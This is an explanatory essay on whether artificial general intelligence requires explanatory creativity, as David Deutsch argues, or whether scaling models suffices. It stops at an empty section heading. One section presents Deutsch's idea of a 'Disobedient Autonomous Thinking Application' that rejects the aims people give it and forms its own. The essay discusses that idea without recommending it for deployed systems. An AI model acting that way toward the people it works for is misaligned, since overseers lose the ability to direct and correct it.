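# Does general intelligence require explanatory creativity, or are more data and compute enough?

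## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine's ability to learn and solve problems in any subject, as people can. The debate is partly about what exactly should count. Large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous collections of text, have come nearest so far. For most of the past decade, they improved because their developers made them bigger and trained them on more text. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that enlarging today's models cannot supply it. Others hold that enlarging them has already supplied, or will supply, whatever general intelligence needs. A third group expects to achieve general intelligence by combining large models with something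 else, such as a search program, experiments, or assumptions about the world that the designers build in.

### Predicting the planets and explaining them

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could use his rules to predict quite precisely where Mars would be a month later, but the rules did not explain why Mars moved that way, and they were little help with anything except orbits. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the motion by proposing that bodies attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses follow from that, and so does much that Kepler's rules did not cover, such as the tides.

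In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated planets orbiting suns, wrote the positions down as long sequences of coordinates, and trained the network to continue the sequences. It did this accurately, even for solar systems it hadn't been trained on. Then they trained it a little further on a small set of examples giving the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its path. A system that had already learned Newton's law should have needed very few of these examples, but this one got the forces wrong. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described its answers, they found a different, nonsensical formula for each slice of the data.

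The network was small by current standards, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, and was trained only on orbits, so the result is limited evidence about the models people now use. But it does show that prediction and explanation, which usually come together in a good physicist, can be separated. A prediction is a claim about what someone will observe, while an explanation is an account of what is there, how it works and why. The dispute is about whether a machine must be able to come up with new explanations to count as generally intelligent, and whether today's way of building models could ever give it that ability.

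### How developers make a large language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, most of which are the strengths of these connections. One large Chinese model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Its successor has 2.8 trillion, according to *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026). Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

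Training begins with pretraining, in which the network assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Kimi K2's pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. Compute is the amount of calculation training takes, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2's pretraining.

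Pretraining makes a model good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions, so developers then use reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score sometimes reflects human raters' preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. A verifier lets developers train a model on problems for which nobody has written out a solution. Earlier work had indicated that trial and error alone, without worked examples from people, could produce strong reasoning, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the method to a model with a trillion parameters.

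The last ingredient comes after training, when a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave a sugar cube, with an argument for it. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, and answered with the coffee bean. Users can often choose how much of this reasoning a model does. *Exstill* (2026) reports that increasing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100, with no change to its parameters, raised its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly two and a half times as many tokens.

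### Two senses of scaling

"Scaling" means improving a model by using more parameters, data and compute. In the narrow sense, it covers only pretraining, with a bigger network, more text and a longer run. In the broad sense, it also covers more reinforcement learning and more reasoning time. People switch between the two senses, understandably, because the industry has also broadened what it scales. Progress over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 the gains had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from compute at the time of use.

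Using compute to train a larger model and using it for longer reasoning seem to have partly different effects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares a larger and a smaller model from the same family. The larger one did much better on tests of knowledge, as its developers expected, because a model with more parameters retains more of its pretraining data. But both models also improved on those tests when they had more time to reason.

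The answer can depend on which sense of scaling is meant. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a short survey of the field, Bennett (2025) argues that enlarged models struggle with novelty and always will, because there are by definition few examples of it. This is a strong objection to scaling in the narrow sense, since a network fitted to a fixed collection of text has least to learn from where the collection has few examples. It is a weaker objection to scaling in the broad sense, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own attempts and can be rewarded for one that appears in no book. The difficulty is then how to score the attempts. A verifier can check a proof or a program, but nobody has one for a new theory of, say, the causes of inflation.

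Deutsch (2019) raises an objection that applies to both senses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped" if the goal is AGI. Predicting the next token and satisfying a verifier are both testable objectives, so if he is right, adding reinforcement learning to pretraining only extends a technique that is wrong for AGI.

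Bennett classes o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a hybrid because it combines a learned network with a structured process of reasoning. Many people would call the same model a success for scaling, so without clearer definitions it can be used as evidence for both approaches. The broad sense of scaling defined above includes o3 and similar models, because the same network produces the chain of thought and any verifier is used only during training. A hybrid approach either combines the learned model with a distinct component (such as a search procedure, a verifier that it consults while working, explicit programs or a separately trained model of the world) or builds structure into the network by design. The boundary is still not perfectly sharp, and some of the most impressive recent systems are close to it.

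### What would count as general intelligence

Most definitions in the technical literature concern performance. The simplest requires human-level results across a broad range of tasks, which is intuitive but doesn't specify which tasks or which humans. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more exact definition. They measure how well an agent achieves its goals in every environment that a computer program could generate, multiply each score by 2 to the power of minus K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and add up the results. Simple environments count for most, but an agent needs to do well in very many to score highly. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because no procedure computes K in general. Bennett also objects that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so a suitable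 choice of machine can make any agent score as optimal.

In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles that AI companies now use as a benchmark, shifted the emphasis from skill to how efficiently a system acquires it. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a million practice games and the other needed a hundred, the second is more intelligent by Chollet's measure. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) combines the two ideas in a working definition: the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information.

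Judged by performance, AI systems have advanced considerably. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence predates December 2025, had listed mathematics problems requiring "novel insight" among the things most experts agreed such systems could not do. The systems still fail at some tasks that people find easy.

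In his 2019 essay, Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that can create understanding, by which he means explanatory knowledge, and he equates human-level intelligence with thinking in this sense. He considers an explanation good if its details are hard to vary without spoiling it. On his view, an AGI invents and revises its own aims, so a tester can't write down a fixed criterion of success beforehand, and even a high benchmark score doesn't measure general intelligence.

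Roitblat (2025) does not share Deutsch's definition of general intelligence but also worries about benchmarks. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* defines general intelligence by the full range of problems that people solve, which sounds like a performance standard, but denies that passing a test shows how the machine passed it. Roitblat illustrates this with an old puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program can work through the possible arrangements and report that none fits. Someone could instead notice that the missing squares were the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Both methods correctly find that the task is impossible, but the colour argument also explains why and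 applies to bigger boards. A test that records only the answer cannot distinguish the two methods.

The two kinds of definition differ less the more literally one takes the words "any domain". A machine that learned every existing human job quickly and did it well, without ever originating a new theory, would meet most performance standards that anyone has tried to apply, but not Deutsch's definition. A defender of performance definitions can reply that originating theories is itself a human task, so the definition should include it. Bennett comes close to this position by requiring an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. Under that standard, the two camps want much the same machine, though they still disagree about whether a test could identify it.

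### Two claims that people run together

The question in the title contains two claims, and a person can hold either without the other.

- **(a)** General intelligence requires explanatory creativity: the ability to produce new explanations that were neither contained in existing knowledge nor derivable from it.
- **(b)** Scaling cannot produce explanatory creativity.

Deutsch accepts both. He thinks the brain is a universal computer, so some program must be capable of everything a person can do. He accepts (b) because he thinks nobody yet understands what kind of program that is, not because he thinks machines are limited. On the podcast Strange Loop (Sana, *David Deutsch*), he praised language models as useful and said they were going in "a great direction", but one almost opposite to AGI.

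Someone can agree with Deutsch about (a) and think him wrong about (b). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put such a case to him in a conversation on 24 September 2025, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes. In Altman's example, a future model, GPT-8, works out quantum gravity, the theory physicists lack that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and can say why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch answered that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The test makes a new explanation sufficient for general intelligence, whereas (a) makes it necessary. But it is the natural test for someone who accepts (a) and expects more data and compute to be enough. Deutsch's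 answer also means that he does not treat (b) as true by definition, since he accepts that such a result would count heavily against it.

| | (b) true: scaling cannot produce explanatory creativity | (b) false: scaling can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| **(a) true: general intelligence requires it** | Deutsch; also many advocates of hybrids, who think a large model needs added parts | The ambitious scaling view: large enough models will create explanations |
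| **(a) false: general intelligence does not require it** | A modest scaling view: models can become generally intelligent by performance alone | Scaling brings explanatory creativity too, as a bonus |

The scaling position therefore covers three of the four cells, and an argument against one version may not refute the others. For example, showing that models never create explanations would refute the ambitious view but not the modest one.

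Some doubts about scaling do not fit on the grid. Bakshi starts from a performance definition but still concludes that scaling alone cannot reach AGI, arguing that general intelligence must meet twenty-three separate requirements from fields as different as anthropology and law. Bakshi gives explanatory creativity no special weight in that argument.

The grid also puts Deutsch in the same cell as many advocates of hybrids, although they disagree sharply about what to do next. When his hosts at Sana asked what a sign of progress would be, Deutsch said it would be a theory, in a book or a paper, of what general intelligence is. Advocates of hybrids think builders can make progress without one. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) returned to the planet task, but gave the network continuous coordinates instead of tokens, added noise to its training examples, and limited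 its input to the most recent positions. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it was given a long history of positions, but developed an internal representation of Newton's forces when the history was short. The changes built in general assumptions, none of which stated the law of gravity. Deutsch could still fairly say that the researchers took the creative step, since they already knew the law and chose the short history because in Newtonian mechanics the next position depends only on the last two.

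## The case that general intelligence means creating explanations

Deutsch credits the researchers, rather than their network, with the creative step because of a theory of how anyone comes to know anything. Most of the theory comes from Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science. Deutsch has applied it to machines in much the same form for fifteen years, in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), his essay *Creative Blocks* (shortened version, Oxford Martin School, 2012), his 2019 essay, and interviews since. The argument has five steps.

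1. Observations do not yield theories. However many sunrises someone records, nothing in the record explains why the sun rises. Popper concluded that induction, the supposed process of deriving general theories from repeated experience, does not happen.
2. Knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People meet a problem, guess at explanations, and look for errors in their guesses by argument and experiment.
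3. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, can choose among guesses that somebody has already made. It cannot make a new one.
4. People are universal explainers: there is nothing explicable that a person could not, in principle, come to explain. They owe this to the program their brains run, so a computer could run such a program too.
5. Training towards a fixed, testable objective will not produce that program. Explaining includes deciding what is worth explaining and what would count as success, and a fixed objective settles both beforehand.

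Deutsch argues that general intelligence requires explanatory creativity mainly because he thinks explainers are universal. He concludes that scaling cannot supply that creativity because of his doubts about Bayesian updating and fixed objectives.

### Persephone and the tilted Earth

If knowledge starts with guesses, people need a way to tell good guesses from bad ones. Deutsch's test is whether an explanation is hard to vary, and in *The Beginning of Infinity* he illustrates it with the seasons.

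In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release on the condition that Persephone go back to him for part of every year. While she is away, Demeter grieves and makes the earth cold and barren. The myth accounts for winter, but almost every detail could be different, because nothing about winter requires an abduction or a contract. Persephone could have escaped instead and gone back each year for revenge. A Norse story about a war between the god of spring and the forces of cold accounts for winter just as well.

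The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round the Sun. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the Sun for half the year, when it gets longer days and more direct sunlight. The explanation needs each of these details. Without the tilt, for example, the seasons would almost disappear. The tilt also has consequences that nobody added to explain Greek winters, such as opposite seasons in the northern and southern hemispheres. If the Greeks had learned that Australia was warm while Greece was cold, they could have kept their myth by saying that Demeter chills only the region around her. Defenders of the tilted axis could not have made a similar change if travellers had found winter everywhere at once.

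Both accounts are testable, and the myth passes its test, since it predicts a winter every year and winter comes. An explanation can therefore be testable and pass its tests without being good. Someone who scored the two accounts only on their forecasts of the weather in Athens would rate them equally. This matters for machines because developers train them on scores.

A weakness of the criterion is that Deutsch gives no procedure for measuring how hard an explanation is to vary. Statisticians similarly penalise models with many adjustable parameters, but counting parameters doesn't identify what is wrong with the Persephone myth, which is short and contains no numbers. In practice, people judge how hard an explanation is to vary by arguing about it. Deutsch would accept that, because he considers criticism creative, but it leaves outsiders without an agreed way to check a machine's explanations.

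### Where a new idea comes from

The full text of Deutsch's 2012 essay includes an example about calendars, which participants in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quote and argue over. Deutsch had seen "19" at the start of the year's number on thousands of consecutive days, but he was not surprised when it changed to "20". Someone who simply assumed that the future would resemble the past would have expected "19" again.

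Several participants objected that Deutsch had picked a very stupid statistician. They said that a learner that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no better guess, but one that has seen the whole century can work out how the digits roll over, and a person who has been to school knows much more. One of them argued that the brain fits a complex theory to an enormous body of connected experience, so the operation is still "essentially Bayesian". Another defended Deutsch by pointing out that more data does not help if the process behind it changes. A learner that read the calendar every second instead of every day would have 86,400 times as many observations and still make the same mistake.

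The objectors seem right that a learner with broad enough experience would not be fooled by the year 2000. But it would avoid the mistake by using a theory of how calendars work, and we would still have to explain where that theory came from. In Deutsch's view, schooling does not fully explain it. He told his interviewers at Sana that nobody can pour knowledge into another person. The listener has to guess what the speaker means, using the words as clues, which is why no two people have quite the same version of their native language.

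Bayes' rule shows more exactly what he thinks is missing. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

To use Bayesian updating, someone must already have a hypothesis, a starting probability for it, and a figure for how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Deutsch applies this to a prehistoric child who watches an adult cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling, and has to guess what the adult is trying to do. If "making a fire" is not among the child's hypotheses, updating will never add it, and will only favour whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

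Popper and the philosopher David Miller made the stronger claim in 1983 that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) uses this claim against current AI. Suppose two balls are each equally likely to be white or black, independently of each other. The hypothesis that both are white has a probability of 1/4. When the first ball turns out to be white, this rises to 1/2, which looks like inductive support. But "both are white" is equivalent to two statements combined, "the first is white" and "if the first is white, so is the second". The observation raises the probability of the first statement from 1/2 to 1, but lowers the probability of the "if" statement from 3/4 to 1/2. Popper and Miller proved that evidence can never raise the probability of an "if" statement of this kind, which they took to be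 the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

Many Bayesians reject this way of dividing up a hypothesis. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether both balls come from an all-white bag or an all-black one. Drawing one white ball then raises the probability that the next is white from 1/2 to 1, even though nobody has seen the next ball. That is what most people mean by learning from experience. Deutsch's argument doesn't depend on the theorem, though. In the bag example, somebody had to think of the two possibilities before drawing the first ball, and he claims that updating could not have produced them. Thomas makes the same point about real research, arguing that adding a hypothesis and giving it a starting probability is already a creative act.

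A Bayesian can reply by putting every possibility on the list from the start. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner whose hypotheses are all the programs a computer could run. Shorter programs start with more weight, by much the same formula that Legg and Hutter later used for environments. The learner eliminates programs that contradict the observations and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. If a computable law governs the data, a program for that law is already on the list. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction*, an introduction to the method, argues that the textbook instruction "form a hypothesis" is not an algorithm, because it leaves the crucial part undefined. Solomonoff's learner doesn't need that step because it starts with every hypothesis it will consider.

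But the list is too long to search. It includes about 10³⁰¹ programs that are exactly 1,000 bits long, and no general procedure can determine which of them would ever finish running. A list also doesn't seem to contain an idea in the sense that a person has one. The set of all possible strings of letters contains every sentence of Newton's *Principia*, but someone who defines that set by writing down the alphabet hasn't contributed to physics. One participant in the *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discussion argued that creativity "is just search". Another replied that this was true but no more helpful than calling dark matter "just physics".

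But the first participant also made a better version of the point, that experience with earlier problems can guide the search. Chess grandmasters consider fewer bad moves than beginners do because they remember so many positions. Something similar may be true of language models. Pretraining could give a model a sense of which ideas are worth trying, so that it never has to work through the 10³⁰¹. Whether guidance learned from old ideas can lead to a really new one is an empirical question that the argument about Bayes' rule does not settle. Deutsch accepts that the quest for understanding is a search through a space of ideas in the broadest sense, but he denies that the search has a predetermined objective.

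He also disputes that creativity is only recombination. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he said that the only false word in "creativity is just mixing things together" is "just". Pterodactyls evolved in small steps from animals that could not fly, and the design of the wing was nowhere in those ancestors. Similarly, skyscrapers were not already there when people were banging rocks together. This seems right, but it also weakens a common argument against language models. If many small recombinations can add up to something new in evolution and architecture, the fact that a model "just" predicts one token after another does not show that its output can't be new.

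### Are people universal explainers?

Deutsch's case that AGI is possible rests on the universality of computation. He writes in the Oxford Martin School version of his essay that a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes, given enough time and memory. This includes brains, which are physical objects. A person can also work through the steps of any program by hand, so a brain with enough time and paper can do anything a computer can. He told Sana that a brain, a chess engine and a language model are equal in this respect and differ only in their programs.

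Universal computation alone doesn't show that people can explain everything, since a universal computer running a spreadsheet explains nothing. Deutsch also needs the claim that the human program has no limits on what it can explain. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged this claim with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults fell in the lowest literacy level, which includes people who can't add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that the difference lies in people's software, not their hardware. That may be true, but it is hard to see what would count against it. He could attribute any failure to software, so this part of his theory looks rather easy to vary, which is a flaw by his own standard for explanations.

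The claim matters because it means a system either has explanatory creativity or lacks it. If the ability comes in degrees, a model that can explain a little may be on its way to explaining a lot, and Deutsch would be wrong that language models are heading in almost the opposite direction from AGI. His main evidence for a sharp break is the difference between people and apes. He argues that apes can learn useful behaviours from each other, but without understanding what the behaviours are for. People can also make jumps that evolution cannot. An aircraft designer can propose a completely different tail in one sentence, and an engineer can criticise the idea without building it, whereas evolution has to pass through a series of animals that can all survive. Evolution could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because large ones arrive millions of years apart and nothing would favour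 the early stages.

Deutsch infers from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees that the missing idea "cannot be all that difficult", and that a single breakthrough might be enough. One of the LessWrong participants pointed out that this doesn't follow, because chimpanzees might have three of the four abilities that general intelligence needs. The fourth would then account for the difference but be useless without the others. Supporters of scaling could also use the genetic argument, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and a small genetic change might have produced much of the difference by making more of the same thing. In Deutsch's account, by contrast, creativity came first, and the culture it allowed people to pass on then made a larger memory useful.

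### Chess and disobedience

The fifth step, about fixed objectives, bears most directly on how developers now train models. Deutsch explains it with chess. From any position there is a finite tree of possible continuations, and a chess program has to find one that leads to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search in full. He argues that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the search further to the branches likely to lead to that goal.

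A person playing chess might aim for the most interesting continuation instead of a winning one, try to win with an amusing arrangement of pieces, bring in an idea from another interest, invent a new game or stop playing. Deutsch thinks an AGI would have to be capable of all this, so its designers can't build one by extending the approach that improved chess programs, which works by excluding such thoughts.

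Deutsch calls the ability "disobedience" and says that builders should aim for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He means a program that can reject the aims other people have given it and form its own. Refusing a request isn't enough to qualify. Language models often refuse requests because their developers trained them to, which is a kind of obedience. Deutsch admits that disobedience is awkward to test, and imagines a school with compulsory disobedience lessons and an exam at the end of term.

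A program with a fixed goal can still find surprising ways to reach it. Game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning, for example, have found strong moves that experts had not considered. Deutsch can accept this, because his claim is more about new aims than new means. But then it matters how much of science consists of inventing new aims. Many great discoveries answered questions that other people had already asked, and we would still call a physicist who solved a well-known problem creative.

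The full version of the 2012 essay has another argument, which would cover these cases too. Suppose someone wants a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter and, as a specification, lists the explanations they would accept. Any explanation on the list isn't new, because the person had to create it to write the list. But a participant in the *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discussion pointed out that a specification doesn't have to be a list of answers. It is often much easier to recognise a solution than to find one. A program could generate hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare these with existing data, and whoever wrote the comparison would not need to know the answer.

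Deutsch's best answer is that agreement with the data is not enough. Countless bad explanations fit any set of observations, as the myth of Persephone fits the Greek winter. An automatic judge would have to recognise good explanations, and he thinks that requires the same ability as creating them. He similarly argues that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from conversation whether they are talking to a person or a machine, needs a thinking judge. The need for such a judge is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to train a model to produce theories in fields without a verifier. But an imperfect judge can still be useful in training if it rates better attempts above worse ones often enough. How much imperfect judges can improve a model seems to be a question for experiment, and Deutsch's argument gives no reason to think that they can't improve it at all.

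### What evolution produced

Evolution has no foresight or understanding, but it produced people, who have both. It did so without aiming at explanation, since natural selection favours only genes that get copied. This seems to be a counterexample to the claim that optimising for one fixed thing cannot produce a creative mind.

Deutsch's own theory of human origins strengthens the counterexample. If creativity had evolved because innovation was useful, he argues, progress should have taken off as soon as people were capable of it. Instead, almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and in a typical generation nobody benefited from any innovation. He concludes that selection must have favoured the ability to pick up existing culture. To learn how to make a fire, children had to guess what each of the adult's actions was for. They could also have used this ability to think of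 a longer-lasting campfire, but he told Sana that such thoughts were very rare.

On Deutsch's account, explanatory creativity arose as a by-product of pressure to copy human culture. Pretraining also pressures a language model to copy human culture, in the form of text, so his argument might suggest that pretraining could have the same result. He also holds that nobody can imitate complicated new behaviour without understanding its purpose. If that applies to language models, skilful imitation would be a sign of understanding.

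Deutsch does not apply it to language models, because he denies that they do what people do. Gustav Söderström, one of his interviewers at Sana, suggested that early humans who understood the explanation behind a behaviour could learn it from a few examples instead of many, and Deutsch agreed. A child who sees someone make a fire a few times has to guess the purpose, while a network that reads trillions of tokens may be able to continue the text from patterns that involve no such guess. This is a reasonable answer, but the issue then depends on what a particular kind of training produces, and no longer on a general principle about objectives.

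Deutsch considers an experiment in which AGIs evolve from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He objects that if it succeeded it would be "the most immoral in history", because of the suffering along the way, and adds that nobody knows how to stop such a population from getting stuck in a static culture, as ours did. He does not claim that the experiment would fail, so he accepts that a process with no understanding might create an explainer. But the evolution of our ancestors is the only known case, so we have very little idea how often such a process would succeed. The example of evolution shows that such a process can create an explainer, but gives no particular reason to think that training on text would.

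### Turning the view into definitions

Deutsch's texts are philosophical, and an engineer might ask exactly what a machine needs. Building on Deutsch and Popper, Thomas defines explanatory knowledge as knowledge that comes from conjecture, criticism and error correction, posits mechanisms behind what people observe, and supports conclusions about what would happen if someone intervened. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the system's ability to use that knowledge. An AGI, by his definition, is a non-biological system that can go on creating and improving explanatory knowledge without limit.

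Like Chollet's measure, this definition makes intelligence a matter of efficiency, but in creating explanations rather than acquiring skills. By this definition, evolution has no intelligence, because the knowledge it creates, in the form of DNA that helps organisms survive, isn't explanatory. Current AI systems can likewise have high competence and low intelligence. Thomas presents these definitions as conventions, so they don't themselves show that scaling will fail.

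The argument for that conclusion is about errors, so Thomas calls the approach error-centric. A system's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses it can represent. A pocket calculator's is tiny. If the calculator ignores the usual order of operations, it cannot discover the mistake, because it cannot represent a different rule. Thomas calls errors like this unreachable. A language model's hypothesis space is much larger but, in Thomas's view, fixed in the same way. Once developers have chosen the network's architecture, its set of tokens and its maximum input length, training can only select among the probability distributions that the network can express. Extra reasoning time only changes how the model samples from the selected distribution. A general intelligence would have to be able to change its own hypothesis space.

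This argument is more precise than anything in Deutsch's essays, but it proves less than it appears to. The distributions may be fixed, but they are distributions over text, and text can describe theories that nobody has thought of. One could also describe a human brain as a fixed architecture whose connections vary in strength, yet Thomas assumes that people are generally intelligent. Deutsch's argument from universality strengthens this objection, because it implies that the program matters rather than the limits of the machine. Thomas also counts adding external memory as a change to the hypothesis space, and developers already add it to their models. Engineers, not the models, make this change, but people don't design their own brains either.

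A second argument is that observations alone do not generally reveal causes. When the needle of a barometer falls, a storm often follows, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one. Someone who only watched barometers and weather would see a reliable connection but could not tell from the observations alone whether the needle causes the storm, the storm causes the needle to fall, or low pressure causes both. In the standard notation, P(storm | needle low) differs from P(storm | do(needle low)), where "do" means that someone sets the needle. Thomas shows that, in general, no amount of Bayesian updating on observations can recover the second quantity without assumptions about which mechanism an action changes.

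The result is sound, and it limits what can be learned by watching. How much it limits current models is less clear. Their training text is full of reports by people who intervened, from laboratory experiments to complaints about a repair that didn't work, and in reinforcement learning a model acts and gets a response. Thomas could fairly answer that learning the results of other people's experiments is not the same as being able to design one.

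Thomas also tries to explain why language models so often seem creative. In a long conversation, the person asks the questions, notices the mistakes, brings in outside facts and decides which line of thought to continue. People also tend to publish the conversations that went well. The person and model together may create new knowledge, but Thomas attributes the model's apparent intelligence to the person. An advantage of this theory is that people can test it by giving the model less help and seeing what happens.

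### The quantum gravity test

Testing a machine for general intelligence is hard to reconcile with the rest of Deutsch's view. He holds that an AGI has no fixed criterion of success, and told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. Thomas similarly says that no test could be definitive. Critics may find this ironic, since Popper is best known for demanding that scientific theories be testable. If people claim that machines lack some quality but will not say how to detect it, they could keep making that claim whatever machines achieve.

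Deutsch did say he would be convinced by Altman's imagined GPT-8 if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how. As quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI ...*, Altman wanted the model to tell "its story of how it did it", but allowed that the result might still look like a language model's output. Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to receive an award. According to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*, his host, Mathias Döpfner, asked about his favourite book, which was Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

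Deutsch cared about the story as well as the physics. In remarks that The Decoder quotes, he said that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". But a language model can write a plausible story about almost anything, including why it became interested in quantum gravity. A judge would need evidence that the story was true, such as records showing that the model took up the problem without anyone suggesting it.

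Windows Central objects that a model might solve quantum gravity without being good at anything else. Deutsch could say yes to Altman because he thinks explanatory creativity is universal, so a program that can create one deep explanation could in principle create any other. Someone who rejects that universality should regard solving quantum gravity as evidence only of exceptional ability in physics, and would want to see what else the machine could do.

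VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a "candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results that AI systems helped to produce in ten days of November. The framework is still only a candidate, and physicists already had several. VentureBeat also notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The framework therefore does not pass Altman's test, which requires a real solution to a problem the model chose itself.

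Some people suspect that critics will always find a condition like this. Within a week of the news that AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI had ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. Deutsch was already insisting in 2019 that an AGI would choose its own objectives, so the charge doesn't work well against him, though it may be fair against the colleague.

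It is harder to work out what Deutsch should make of the proofs. He told Naval that people create knowledge in mathematics by conjecture, just as they do in physics or psychology, so he can't dismiss a proof just because it is mathematics. But he also told Sana that adding 357 to 753 is "mindless", because it is an intellectual game with a well-defined objective. Proving somebody else's conjecture has a well-defined objective too, though most mathematicians would not call it mindless. Deutsch does not seem to have said publicly which of these descriptions fits the proofs of autumn 2026.

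## The case that scaling is enough

Deutsch thinks AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Defenders of scaling think researchers have had most of the important ideas for decades, but until recently lacked the computing power and data to find out how good they were.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the historical argument for scaling in two pages. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. The lesson is bitter because it went against what most of his colleagues were trying to do.

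His best-known example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to give computers a human understanding of the game. In Go, twenty years later, programs that searched and learned by playing themselves overtook programs built on expert knowledge. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded facts about phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks that learn which features to detect.

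In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first, and then progress levelled off. Sutton attributes this to researchers planning as if they will always have the computers they have now, even though computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Methods that improve with more computation therefore get better with almost no extra work, unlike methods that need more human experts to improve.

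These are only four fields, and a program's performance is easy to score in all of them, so they don't show that the lesson holds where scoring is hard. The essay also gives less support to large language models than people often assume. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, and an advocate of hybrids could agree. He also wants machines that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", which is consistent with Deutsch's view. A model pretrained on human text contains much of what people have discovered, and Sutton himself made that complaint about language models in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

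### Why predicting text might require understanding

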